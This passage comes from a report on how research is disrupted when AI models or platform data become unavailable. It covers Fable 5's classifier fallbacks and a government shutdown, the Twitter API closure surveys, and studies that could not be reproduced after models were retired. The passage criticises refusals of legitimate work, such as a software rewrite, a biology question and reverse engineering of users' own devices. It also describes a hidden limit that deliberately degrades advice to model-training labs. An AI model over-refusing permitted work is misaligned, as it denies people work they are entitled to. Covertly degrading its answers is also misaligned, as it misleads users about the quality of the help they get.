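Anthropic's own test results show that scores are easier to interpret when fallbacks are visible. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of programming tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, a safeguard was triggered and Opus 4.8 finished the task. An outside tester who could see the fallback notices would know that Fable 5's score came from a mixture of two models. If Anthropic had hidden every fallback, the tester would probably have concluded that Fable 5 was slightly worse at programming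 than Mythos 5.

Hidden limits can also harm research that doesn't study the model itself. A lab might ask Fable 5 for help with the software that trains its own experimental model. If the advice is deliberately poor, the lab's model may perform worse, and the researchers may blame the idea they were testing. Once a provider has admitted to hidden limits, researchers have reason to wonder whether any bad answer on a related subject was deliberate, even if the limits didn't affect it.

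### Visible limits on scientists

Researchers still lose time when their requests are openly blocked, and these blocks have probably affected more academics than the hidden limits did. Anthropic's early figures showed that fewer than 5% of Fable 5 sessions involved a visible fallback. That share of sessions isn't directly comparable with the 0.03% of traffic figure for the hidden limits, but the gap is large.

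Rob Patro leads a genomics software lab and develops salmon, a widely used program for measuring gene activity. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking Fable 5 on launch day to plan a rewrite of salmon in another programming language. The classifier immediately rejected the request and offered him Opus 4.8. Patro had already converted several other programs with Opus models, and he later completed the new version of salmon without the stronger Fable 5.

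In August Anthropic updated its biology classifiers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* reports that biology-related fallbacks, in which Claude Opus 5 handles a request instead of Fable 5, dropped by about 85% in the company's tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so researchers in those fields benefited least.

The improvement did not carry over to every later model. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a test in September that used a question from Joshua Quick, a molecular biologist at the University of Birmingham. He asked how a chemical treatment removes human cells from clinical samples so that researchers can study the microbes in them. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 and four open-weight models all answered, and two of the open-weight models scored higher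 than Opus 5. The test used a single question and one expert judge, so it is poor evidence about which model is best. But it shows that a scientist whose question a closed model refuses may find a good answer elsewhere, in this case for as little as five cents.

### The export control directive, June 2026

On Friday 12 June, three days after Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order applied both inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

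Anthropic responded by shutting off both models for all customers, including Americans, because it had no reliable way to check every user's nationality. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Willison (2026), under the same title, published the log of a script that had been sending Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute. The first failed request was at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the order, and returned an error message recommending Opus 4.8.

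The government feared that hostile users could get around Fable 5's safeguards ("jailbreak" it) and use the model to find security flaws. Anthropic replied that the technique it had seen was narrow, exposed only minor, already known flaws, and gave results that other public models could match. Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford, saw no factual basis for the order. But *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes a security researcher who thought Anthropic had invited such treatment by promoting its models as dangerous.

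On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group, which Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July after nearly three weeks offline. *Fable's return and fallout* reports that Anthropic had meanwhile added new safeguards to address a weakness that Amazon researchers had found. A researcher who began testing Fable 5's security skills in June and resumed in July was therefore testing a model with different safeguards under the same name.

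For US universities, the most worrying part of the order was its treatment of foreigners already in the country. Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order* explains the "deemed export" rule behind it, under which giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export to that person's home country. A professor who shared the lab's Fable 5 account with a doctoral student from India would legally have been exporting the model to India.

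Universities normally avoid most of these problems through the fundamental research exclusion. As North Dakota State University explains in *What should I do prior to bringing an international visitor to campus?*, they can generally include foreign nationals in research without a licence if the work is free of restrictions on publication or access. They can also share technology and software that results from such research. Fable 5 was a company's product and the government had restricted access to it, so the exclusion probably would not have covered it.

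No university had to answer that question, because Anthropic had shut the model off for everyone. If the company had been able to verify nationality, American members of a lab might have kept working while their foreign colleagues lost access. Researchers abroad would have been even worse off. The order's wording apparently covered even the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release.

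There is little evidence that the shutdown ended particular academic projects. Kahn and Bove write mainly about Anthropic, its investors and its relations with the government, and Greenberg Traurig advises companies. Patro mentions the shutdown only as background to his complaints about the classifiers. This is probably largely because Fable 5 had been public for three days, too short a time for many researchers to have built a study around it. The same order against a model that had been in use for a year would have interrupted far more work.

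### Government-approved release of GPT-5.6 Sol

Two weeks after the directive, OpenAI limited the release of a new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at the Trump administration's request. Only about 20 customers could use it at first, and the government had to approve each one. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not name the customers. OpenAI called the arrangement temporary, expected a broader release within weeks and objected to making this kind of approval the norm.

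An executive order President Trump had signed earlier in June set up a framework for the government to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Participation was officially voluntary, and officials were still working out the details. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was deciding who got access company by company, without any law or formal process.

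Staged release can delay independent checks of a model, though it doesn't disrupt studies already under way. During the restricted period, approved customers and the government can learn what the model does, while most academics have to rely on the company's account. A month's delay would matter little to a historian who uses AI to label old newspapers, but more to a team trying to test a model's risks before millions of people start using it. After the Fable dispute, Anthropic promised to give federal authorities early access to its frontier models, so outside researchers may again have to wait behind government testers.

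### Blocked reverse engineering, November 2026

Reverse engineering means figuring out how a finished device or program works without its designers' plans or source code. In autumn 2026, many people were using AI coding agents to reverse engineer things they owned, for example to remove ads from a smart television or revive a gadget its maker had abandoned. They mainly used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which shares its name with the model OpenAI withdrew in 2023.

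On 10 November, Koebler (2026) reported in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'* that Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety checks had begun to stop reverse engineering work. Claude refused to decompile programs (turn them back into readable code). OpenAI warned some Codex users and restricted the accounts of others. One person who had used Codex on Samsung televisions said OpenAI had banned his account for "cyber abuse". A project that helped people reverse engineer software and games also shut down.

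Koebler saw this as large AI companies protecting other large companies from their customers. But Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, wrote that the blocks were "mostly accidental", that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex, and that the company was fixing the problem. Accidental blocks are plausible, because someone examining his own television may make almost the same requests as someone looking for a way to attack other people's.

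Anthropic's blocks were probably more deliberate, at least in part. Its June system card gave no separate Fable 5 score for ProgramBench, a benchmark in which a model must rebuild a program from only the finished version and its documentation. Anthropic said its cybersecurity classifiers block this kind of task. Researchers who want to run the benchmark on Fable 5 therefore face the same obstacle as the hobbyists.

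Koebler's evidence is mostly social media posts, so it cannot show how many people lost access. He describes hobbyists and independent developers, not academics, but university researchers who study what smart devices record about their owners use similar methods. If a provider bans an account that a whole lab shares, unrelated projects stop too, even if the ban was a mistake.

### Comparing the cases

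| Case | Who decided | Notice to users | Visible to users? | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, 2023 | OpenAI | Three days | Yes | Partial: researchers could apply for temporary access |
| Fable 5's hidden limits | Anthropic | System card on release day | No | Visible limits announced within about two days |
| Fable 5 shutdown | US government; Anthropic extended it to Americans | Hours at most | Yes | Fable 5 returned on 1 July |
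| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, at the government's request | Restricted from the start | Yes | OpenAI expected wider release within weeks |
| Reverse engineering, 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic, through automated checks | None reported | Yes: refusals, warnings and bans | OpenAI promised a fix |

The notice periods that providers now publish would have helped in few of these cases, because they apply when a company retires a model in the ordinary way. They do not cover a shutdown ordered by a government, or a classifier that blocks one kind of request while the model remains on sale.

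Public protest worked faster here than it had against Twitter. OpenAI and Anthropic both changed course within days, perhaps because the critics included well-known AI researchers and paying customers who could move to a competitor. But neither company restored everything it had removed, and less prominent users may have had less success. Limits are also more likely to be reported when companies disclose them. Critics found Fable 5's hidden limits because Anthropic had described them in the system card. If another provider has weakened its model's answers without saying so, the change may have gone unreported.

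In the Codex case, academics had the clearest losses because they had published work that nobody could repeat once the model was gone. Commercial developers lost a tool too, but those who only needed working code could move to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Fable 5's hidden limits targeted organisations building large models. Most of these are companies, but non-profit and university teams that train open models do similar work. The export control directive affected the most people by far. Businesses had to find every internal tool that called Fable 5 and switch it to another model, while academics had had little time to become dependent on it.

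In nearly all these cases, researchers could switch to another model the same day, whereas those who relied on Twitter data could not replace it that quickly. Whether a study could continue with another model depended on what the original was for. Patro needed a programming assistant, and an older model could do much of the job. Someone measuring Fable 5's own behaviour in June had to wait until July.

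## Surveys and publication counts: how many planned studies were lost

The best-known figure for research lost when Twitter ended free access to its data comes from a September 2023 survey. Researchers reported just over 100 disrupted studies. Other researchers have counted published papers that use Twitter data to see whether the number fell after free access ended. Neither method gives a total for lost studies.

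### The survey of September 2023

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which had led the protests against Twitter's new prices, ran the survey at the request of Reuters, and Sheila Dang reported the results for Reuters that November. The 167 academics and civil society researchers who replied listed 104 disrupted projects: 30 cancelled, 47 stalled and 27 moved to another platform. They listed another 47 as ongoing, although some expected difficulty collecting new data.

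Most respondents said they cancelled or paused projects because of the API changes. One stalled project was about child safety on X. A researcher studying how people on X discuss rape moved the study elsewhere because of legal worries and doubts about the validity of data collected without the API.

Of the 167 respondents, 104 (62%) were concerned about possible legal action over their data or findings. The number of disrupted projects is also 104, by coincidence. Two months before the survey, in July 2023, X had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that had accused it of profiting from harmful posts.

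The coalition emailed the survey to its more than 300 members and to mailing lists for academics who study political communication or social media. Nobody knows how many people received it, so there is no response rate. Researchers whose projects had just collapsed also had more reason to reply than those whose projects were fine. Josephine Lukito, who helped run the survey, sat on the coalition's mutual aid committee, which had spent months helping researchers affected by the closure. Those researchers were probably easier to reach than others.

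A conference talk by Megan Brown in 2024 almost certainly described the same survey. In his notes on the talk, *The Closure of the Twitter Academic API*, Axel Bruns mentions 168 research groups and writes that some 60% of all projects had stalled, stopped or moved. Brown served on the same committee as Lukito, the findings are similar, and one late reply would explain the extra respondent. Adding the two sets of results would therefore count the same projects twice.

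Bruns's notes also say that over half of Twitter researchers cancelled projects for fear of being sued. That can't be right if the 167 respondents cancelled only 30 projects in total. More likely, over half were worried about being sued, and the notes mistakenly report that they all cancelled projects.

The 60% figure has changed meaning too. Dang's numbers give 69% of the 151 projects she lists, or 62% of the 167 respondents, so it isn't clear what total Brown used. *Decentralized Social Media and Artificial Intelligence in Digital Public Health Monitoring* (2025) cites the survey as finding that 60% of "Twitter-based projects" were stalled, cancelled or moved. Readers could easily take that for the share of all Twitter research, but it covers only the projects of people who answered the survey email.

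### The larger numbers from earlier in 2023

The coalition and its allies had published bigger figures before the survey. In February the Knight Institute warned that the closure would disrupt "thousands of projects", but gave no count. In a letter of 3 April, which Nieman Lab reprinted, the coalition reported that researchers had listed over 250 projects that the new prices would put at risk. It also expected at least 76 long-term efforts, such as dashboards and code packages, to end. Together these make up the "more than 300" that news reports quoted.

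The April total is a forecast by people who had good reason to be alarmed. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research collected it with a questionnaire, possibly the online form it circulated in February. That form was also used to organise the open letter and offers of help, so it would have attracted researchers who wanted to protest or needed assistance.

Nobody followed the April projects to see what became of them, and different people may have answered in September, so comparing the two months does not establish that about a third of the expected losses had happened. Some of the April projects may have ended without anyone reporting it in September.

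### What 104 projects can prove

If respondents to the September survey described their projects accurately and no two listed the same one, the closure disrupted at least 104 studies. A stricter count would include only the 30 cancelled projects, since stalled projects may start again.

The survey can't establish what share of Twitter projects the closure disrupted, because no one knows how many were under way in 2023. Suppose there were 2,000. The survey covers 151 of them, of which 104 had been disrupted and 47 were continuing. The share disrupted could then be anywhere from 5%, if every project outside the survey was unharmed, to almost 98%, if every project outside it was disrupted.

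Respondents reported 104 disrupted projects and 47 ongoing ones, so 69% of the reported projects were disrupted. That share applies to projects in general only if the respondents were typical, which is hard to defend. If researchers with a disrupted project were three times as likely to reply as the others, the 104 disrupted projects should count as only about 35, and the true share would be 42%. Nobody measured how much more likely they were to reply.

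*RIP Twitter API* (Murtfeldt, Paik and colleagues, 2024) found 33,306 studies based on Twitter data from 2006 to 2024. That is about 1,750 a year on average, with most of them in the later years. The survey's 151 projects equal less than 9% of even an average year's papers. One project can produce several papers, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the survey missed most Twitter research and probably many of the lost studies.

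### Did the number of Twitter papers fall?

The widely repeated figure of a 13% fall in Twitter studies also comes from Murtfeldt and colleagues. The first version of their paper, *RIP Twitter API*, from April 2024, reported that fall for 2023. The revised version of October 2025 instead reports a 0.6% rise in 2023 and a 13% fall in 2024, according to notes about the paper on the website of media researcher Fabio Giglietto.

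The first count was probably made too early. Databases keep adding a year's papers for months after the year ends, so a search in early 2024 would have missed some papers from 2023. Late additions could still shrink the measured drop for 2024, though the revised count allowed more time for them.

The team searched eight databases for "Twitter" near "data", "API" or "dataset", excluding records that mentioned surveys. The search covered articles, conference papers, dissertations and preprints. The team then read at least 50 results from each database and found that 80% to 97% were relevant. A search like this misses papers whose abstracts mention only "tweets" and papers that call the platform only X. The second group is probably small so far. Saha and Chandrasekharan (2026), in *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)*, found only seven papers from 2023 to 2026 at ICWSM, a leading social media conference,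 that mentioned X but not Twitter.

The fall was only 13%, even though the closure put most large studies out of reach, partly because researchers publish papers long after they collect the data. *Censorship in Democracy* appeared in June 2024 and analysed tweets from February and March 2022. Free access ended while the study was still under way. *Food Access in New York City During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, published in 2025, used data collected in the winter of 2022.

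In a hypothetical field, researchers start 1,000 Twitter studies a year, and each study leads to one paper. Of these papers, 20% come out in the year the study starts, 50% one year later and 30% two years later. Then Twitter closes access, and the number of new studies drops to 600 a year.

| Year after closure | Papers published | Fall from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 920 | 8% |
| Second | 720 | 28% |
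| Third | 600 | 40% |

The closure has prevented 40% of new studies from the start, but a publication count fell by only 8% in the first year. Murtfeldt and colleagues expect their own figures to fall further because much of the research published in 2024 probably used older data.

The size of the fall also depends on how many studies would otherwise have been published. Twitter studies had grown by a median of 25% a year. The 2024 total was 13% below the year before, but 44% below what it would have been if that growth had continued for two years after 2022. However, the median includes the early years, when the field was tiny and a few extra papers could raise the total by a quarter, and by 2022 such fast growth was unlikely to last.

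Smith, Gould and Manley (2025), in *The Rise and Fall of Twitter Data in Urban Analytics*, identified 1,409 papers on cities that used social media data, about 36% of them with data from Twitter. The publication rate for all these papers began to fall in 2021. The rate for Twitter papers began to fall even earlier, and dropped more sharply from 2022. Twitter did not announce the end of free access until February 2023, so that change can't have started the decline. Smith and colleagues say the reasons remain unclear, but suggest that reduced access and fading interest in the platform may both have contributed.

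*A systematic review of social science studies analyzing social media data, 2010-2024* estimated how many papers in 59 journals used such data. The number more than tripled between 2010 and the early 2020s, then levelled off and fell between 2022 and 2024, mostly because fewer papers used Twitter and Facebook data. The review links the fall to the API closures. But Twitter research had surged between 2020 and 2022, during the pandemic and a US election, so some decline would have been normal even without the closures.

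The review itself relied on a commercial model, OpenAI's o4-mini, to identify which papers in a sample of 5,218 analysed platform data, after checking the model against human coders. OpenAI later scheduled o4-mini for shutdown on 23 October 2026, according to *When the Model Retires* (2026). Anyone extending the count to 2026 will probably have to validate another model first.

The most recent figures come from Saha and Chandrasekharan, who examined the titles and abstracts of 2,139 ICWSM contributions. Twitter appeared in 45.7% of those from 2012–2016 and 24.8% of those from 2022–2026. In 2026 alone its share was 15.6%, one paper behind Reddit at 16.1%. Twitter's share was highest a decade ago, so the closure cannot account for all of the decline. Researchers also had language models and generative AI to study, and terms for these appeared in 14.3% of contributions in 2024 and 32.8% in 2026.

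Research on other platforms is an imperfect control group for research on Twitter. A general loss of interest in social media should reduce research on all platforms, but researchers who leave Twitter add to the counts for the platforms they move to. If 100 studies switch from Twitter to Reddit, the gap between the two changes by 200 while the total amount of research stays the same.

Some damage never appears in publication counts. *Auditing the Compliance and Enforcement of Twitter's Advertising Policy* (2023) was published even though its researchers lost their academic access during data collection, along with a data field they used to identify advertisements. A count would still include the paper as a successful Twitter study.

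These counts make it likely that Twitter research has shrunk since 2023 and that the closure is partly responsible, but they don't show how much of the decline the closure caused. The revised figures rule out the claim that the number of papers fell by 13% in the year access ended.

### Is a study lost if it moves?

The 27 projects that changed platforms are the most debatable part of the survey's total, because their researchers were still working and a few may have ended up with a better study. Twitter supplied data for about half of the papers in the systematic review, although only around 21% of Americans used it. YouTube, which about 84% of Americans used, supplied data for 17% of the papers. Sacha Yesilaltay, a misinformation researcher at the University of Zurich, told Research Professional News that academics had drawn too many general conclusions from Twitter alone.

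Researchers can usually move a study to another platform if people discuss its topic on many of them, as they do the HPV vaccine. *Study of Human Papillomavirus Vaccine–Related Social Media Content* reviews work on eight platforms and finds that the number of studies rose markedly after 2019 as researchers expanded to Instagram, TikTok and several Chinese services. Losing Twitter would narrow that literature without ending it, although a finding about TikTok's users might not have held for Twitter's.

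Researchers can't use data from other platforms to answer questions about X itself. Reddit posts, for example, can't show whether X enforces its advertising policy, or whether hate speech on X has increased since Musk bought it. Bot detection has a similar problem, because the programs that run accounts change their behaviour and a detector needs recent examples. *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025) says that work on X now has to rely on old datasets, and that without new ones researchers can't reliably check whether their detectors still work.

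Other studies depend on who uses the platform. Lukito told the Columbia Journalism Review that researchers needed Twitter because so many politicians, journalists and other public figures were on it. A study comparing how members of a parliament argued in public before and after an election would lose most of its subjects if it moved to a site where few of them post. Any study that had followed the same accounts for years would have to start again after such a move.

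Emergencies are harder still, because there is no time to build a new system. After the February 2023 earthquakes in Turkey and Syria, Turkish data scientists used Twitter's API to work out where missing people were and what they needed, then mapped the results for rescue teams. A replacement would have to be a platform where many victims were already posting publicly and where researchers could get the data within hours.

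Akin Unver of Ozyegin University, who was part of the earthquake team, still studies political violence but had to change his method. The closure affected two of his research programmes, one funded by the EU and one by the Turkish government. He found no other platform with data as good, so he replaced the large-scale analysis he had planned with digital ethnography, the close study of a smaller group of users. He expects different results because the new method covers fewer people. He also points out that researchers with a three-year grant can't ask for more money to cover a price that didn't exist when they applied.

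A new platform's data may have gaps that Twitter's did not. *Platforms' Research API Data Access* (2026) compared what users see with what researchers can get, and found that official research APIs leave out whole categories of posts. Meta excludes accounts below a minimum number of followers, and another research API excludes posts by people under 18. The age rule would have removed only 0.64% of posts in the study's own data, but losing those posts would be a serious problem for anyone studying teenagers.

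A moved study counts as lost if its question was about Twitter or about people who mainly used Twitter. Otherwise, it counts as delayed or altered. The survey results don't show how many of the 27 moved studies belong in each group. Excluding all 27 leaves 77 projects that were cancelled or stalled.

### No comparable survey for AI models

No one seems to have run a similar survey of researchers who lost access to an AI model. After Codex was withdrawn and Fable 5 went offline, reporters quoted individual researchers, but nobody counted the affected projects.

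*State of Independent Technology Research 2026* (2026), from the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, comes closest to a count of lost studies. It includes a survey of the coalition's members, in which 72% of the independent AI researchers who answered named a lack of transparency from AI developers as a major barrier to their work. This figure reflects working conditions but doesn't measure how many studies were lost, since a researcher can face a major barrier and still finish every study.

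Other work covers different groups or different harms. For *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues had office workers keep diaries while going without a language model. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) covers users who campaigned to keep GPT-4o. *When the Model Retires* examines how many open-source applications switch models before a shutdown and how many break. Wolfrath and colleagues counted medical papers that named models due for retirement. Their count measures how many studies are exposed rather than how many were harmed.

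*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google, surveyed over 600 scientists about AI and reported that it saves them nearly seven hours a week. OpenAI's *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. Both studies concentrate on how scientists use AI and what they gain from it. But the second shows that a provider can identify many of its academic users, and so could estimate how many were using a model when it was withdrawn. Outsiders can't get that number for Twitter or for any closed model.

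A better survey would start with a list of researchers chosen without regard to whether they had lost anything. Papers that name a closed model are an easy source of names, but they leave out anyone whose only project failed. Grant records and preregistrations (research plans filed before a study begins) would help fill that gap, because they exist whether or not the study was finished. The surveyors would draw a random sample from all these sources and ask about every project that relied on a closed model in the past two years, including those that went well.

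For each disrupted project, survey researchers would need to know which model version it used and what went wrong, since a retired model, a price rise, a refusal and a banned account call for different remedies. They should also ask whether another model could do the job, because a project that only had to switch tools shouldn't count as lost. A second survey a year later would show which stalled projects had restarted.

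Researchers who gave up before they began are the hardest to find, but a later survey by members of the Twitter team offers a way to look for them. *Post-Post-API Age* (Mimizuka, Brown and colleagues, 2025) gathered 180 responses about access to platform data and asked people who had not applied for access why not. For X, 15 said the application process was a problem and only one said they weren't interested in the data. Asking the same question about AI models would separate people who never wanted to study a model from those put off by the price or the terms of service.

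If about 10% of projects had been disrupted, 865 replies from a random sample would be enough to estimate the share to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence. Ithaka S+R's *Buffeted by Change, Researchers Seek Continuity and Investment*, published in October 2026, drew on responses from 4,003 researchers at US institutions, so a few extra questions in a general survey of that size could produce a first estimate. Non-response would still be a problem, but people who lost access to a model would have much less special reason to answer a general survey than one about lost access.

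## Literature audits and repeat runs: what happens to studies when a model is retired

Nobody has surveyed researchers who lost access to an AI model, but most published papers name the models they used. Other researchers can therefore count the papers that used a model that has since been retired, and try to rerun some of the studies. The best count comes from medicine, and the best repeat runs from software engineering.

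### Retired models in the medical literature

Wolfrath and colleagues searched PubMed, the main index of medical research, for papers published since January 2022 that mentioned AI or language models in the title or abstract. They left out reviews, editorials and letters. GPT-4o then read about 61,000 abstracts and listed every existing model that a paper had applied to a medical task. About 14% of the abstracts named at least one.

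The team discarded names too vague to identify a particular model, such as "ChatGPT" or "Claude" on their own, and kept the 50 most common models. That left 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers, with a paper that used three models counted as three mentions. Yearly mentions grew from 9 in 2022 to 4,570 in 2025. OpenAI's models accounted for 65.7% of the total, and GPT-4 alone for 27.8%.

Wolfrath and colleagues then compared each paper's publication date with the model's retirement date. In 41.6% of mentions, the model had already been retired when the paper appeared or was due to be retired within two years. It had already been retired in 2.9% of mentions, but that share was much higher for some short-lived models. Anthropic offered Claude 3.5 Sonnet for 16 months, and a third of the 172 papers that used it came out after it was retired.

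The 41.6% figure is already too low. The audit treated GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini as having no retirement date, but OpenAI has since announced that both will shut down on 14 January 2027. The two models account for 1,426 mentions. If all of these came from papers published in the two years before the shutdown, the share would rise to 58%, but the true figure is somewhat lower because some of the GPT-4o papers came out before mid-January 2025.

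In the same data, roughly 54% of all mentions refer to models that their makers have presumably stopped serving. At the time of the audit, 898 mentions named retired models. Another 3,920 named GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo or o1, which were due to shut down on 23 October 2026. OpenAI's November list of upcoming shutdowns no longer includes these four, so they have presumably gone. The share will rise to about 72% once GPT-5 and the two GPT-4o models shut down, although cloud companies such as Microsoft may serve some of the models for longer.

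Several gaps in the audit make the problem look smaller than it is. The audit covers only abstracts, so it misses papers that name their model later in the text. Two reviewers checked 50 of GPT-4o's extractions and found them 96.2% accurate, and most of the errors were models that GPT-4o had overlooked. The team also had to exclude papers that say only "ChatGPT", which are harder to repeat than any paper in the count. The audit treated open-weight models as permanent, but researchers who rent those models from a hosting company can lose access to them too, as Sarkar found.

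The average time from publication to retirement was 546 days, which is also too high. Researchers keep publishing papers about a model until it retires and for some time afterwards, but the audit stopped counting in March 2026, so it missed later papers that will have had less time before retirement, or none.

### A timeline for GPT-5

GPT-5 will have been available in OpenAI's API for 491 days when it is retired on 11 December 2026. That leaves more time for research if a lab already has funding and ethics approval. Suppose such a lab spends 90 days collecting data and 60 days analysing the results and writing them up, and the journal takes 198 days to reach a final decision, the median that Phillips and Horn found. The table shows how long other researchers would then have to repeat the study on GPT-5.

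| Lab starts | Submits paper | Journal decides | Time left to repeat the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| On release day | Day 150 | Day 348 | 143 days |
| Three months later | Day 241 | Day 439 | 52 days |
| Six months later | Day 332 | Day 530 | None (GPT-5 went 39 days earlier) |

Even 143 days is little time for a second lab to come across the paper, decide it is worth checking and find someone to do the work. Posting the paper online at submission would give other researchers another 198 days.

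The GPT-5 papers in Wolfrath's audit appeared much faster than this, on average about 146 days after the model's release and 345 days before its shutdown. But the audit could only include GPT-5 papers that came out within eight months of the release, so it missed slower studies, which are still appearing.

### How much warning providers give

OpenAI generally promises six months' notice before retiring a model, and Anthropic 60 days. Google gives no minimum in its release notes. The table shows some recent cases, counting each model's life from its release or from the date in its version name.

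| Model | Notice given | Total life |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 183 days | 491 days |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 92 days | 891 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61 days | 427 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60 days | 447 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 11 days | 111 days |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | None in the release notes | 56 days |

OpenAI gave only about half the promised notice for GPT-4o, and its schedule doesn't explain why.

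In 2025, Anthropic gave 189 days' notice that it would retire Claude Opus 3, about three times the notice it gives now. But it now publishes an earliest retirement date for each current model, usually a year after release. Claude Fable 5.2, for example, should remain available until at least 9 November 2027. Anthropic calls these dates tentative, but they are more useful for planning a study than a notice period, because a researcher can check them before choosing a model.

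Models can disappear from a chat window long before they leave the API. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o and three other models would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, the same day as GPT-5. The API versions stayed, so GPT-5 lasted 190 days in ChatGPT, less than half as long as in the API. OpenAI let business and education customers keep GPT-4o in custom chatbots until 3 April, which gave some universities seven more weeks. Researchers who study what the public sees have the least time, because tests by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the API is a poor substitute for the chat window.

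Google has also restricted who can repeat a study. On 18 September 2026, it limited its Gemini 2.5 models to customers who had used them before. A team that had published results with Gemini 2.5 Pro could still rerun its own study, but a lab that had never used the model could not check the results. Google said that the models were not deprecated and would continue "until further notice". According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, Google began sending requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 December, about ten weeks after the restriction.

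The same model can have different retirement dates on different services. Anthropic's dates don't apply on Amazon Bedrock, which sets its own. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a Google customer asked why one model had an October 2026 retirement date on Google's business cloud service and none on its developer API. A researcher who wants to repeat a study after the official retirement date may therefore find the model on another service, although that service may run it with different settings.

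### Attempts to repeat published studies

Retiring a model harms a study only if someone could otherwise have repeated it. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) tested how often that was possible. They examined 85 papers from two leading 2024 software engineering conferences, all describing experiments with language models. Of these, 69 used OpenAI's models. Only 18 of the 69 came with code and data that looked complete, and the team could get only five of the 18 to run.

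The researchers ran each of the five studies up to 30 times, stopping early if the bill reached $500, and checked whether the published figures fell within the middle 95% of the new results. Two studies passed in part, and three failed.

Retired models were one cause among many. Of the 18 studies that had looked complete, six had missing files, six had version problems with other software they relied on, five had bugs in their code, and five used a model that OpenAI had since withdrawn. Several studies had more than one of these faults. Providers were responsible only for the withdrawn models, and the authors could have prevented most of the other faults.

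Five out of 69 understates how often retirement hinders repeat runs, because when a paper comes without code, nobody gets far enough to discover that its model has gone. Five out of 18 is a better guide. As more authors share working code, missing models will probably account for a larger share of the failures.

A failed repeat is hard to explain. One study had tested how well GPT-4 translates programs between programming languages, and reported a success rate of 79.9% for programs written in Python. When Angermeir and colleagues ran the test 15 more times, the rate was around 52% and never went above 56%. The original paper had not said which version of GPT-4 it used, so they had to guess. The gap could come from the version, a difference in the set-up or an error in the original study.

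Another study proposed improving summaries of computer code by adding extra information to the prompt. Most of its experiments used a Codex model that OpenAI withdrew in 2023, so nobody could repeat them. Angermeir's team repeated the experiments that used GPT-3.5 Turbo, again without knowing the exact version. The method still did slightly better than a simpler one for Java, but it now did worse for Python and PHP. This is more serious than a score shifting by a few points, because a reader who adopted the method for Python would have got worse summaries than with the simpler one.

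The most successful repeat was of a tool that organises computer log files. The new runs matched 25 of its 32 published scores and came close on most of the others. The paper specified the exact model version. The other partial success, a study of how well GPT-3.5 finds security flaws, is less convincing. About two-thirds of its figures matched, but one of its measures ranged from 50% to 82% across 30 identical runs, so the published figure was almost certain to fall within the range.

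The fifth study tested whether models could write regular expressions, short formulas that search for patterns in text. Only five of its 26 figures matched, although the broad trends held. Its lead author, Mohammed Latif Siddiq, later worked with Islam-Gomes and other colleagues on *Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025), a study of papers from across the field. They inspected 640 papers from 2020 to 2025, along with any shared code and data, for signs that another researcher would have trouble repeating the work. They did not rerun the studies.

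Only 13.3% of the papers showed no such signs. The most common problems were restricted access or unclear licences (35.9%), missing or incomplete code (35.5%) and unspecified versions of models, data or software (32.2%). Missing code became less common after 2023, but access problems became more common, and the share of papers with version problems rose from 12.5% in 2022 to about 40% in 2024 and 2025.

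Siddiq and colleagues link the increase to the use of commercial models. This is plausible but hard to confirm from their data, because their access category includes both papers that relied on a closed model and papers whose authors forgot to license their own code. Their sample also changed. Earlier papers came from a wide range of journals, conferences and preprints, while most from 2024 and 2025 came from three top conferences.

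The 13.3% figure may be too generous. Siddiq's team reports that 199 papers left out their exact prompts, yet it flagged only 59 for the problem category meant to cover missing prompts. A researcher who needed those prompts would probably have judged the papers more harshly.

Conferences award badges to papers whose code and data reviewers have checked, to encourage better practice. The badges are a weak guide to whether a study can be repeated later. Half of the 34 papers from 2025 with badges in Siddiq's sample still had version problems. Angermeir's team found that half of 16 papers with a badge for reusable material no longer met the requirements a year later. Reviewers check whether the code runs at the time of review, but a company can later withdraw the commercial model it uses.

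### When a model changes under the same name

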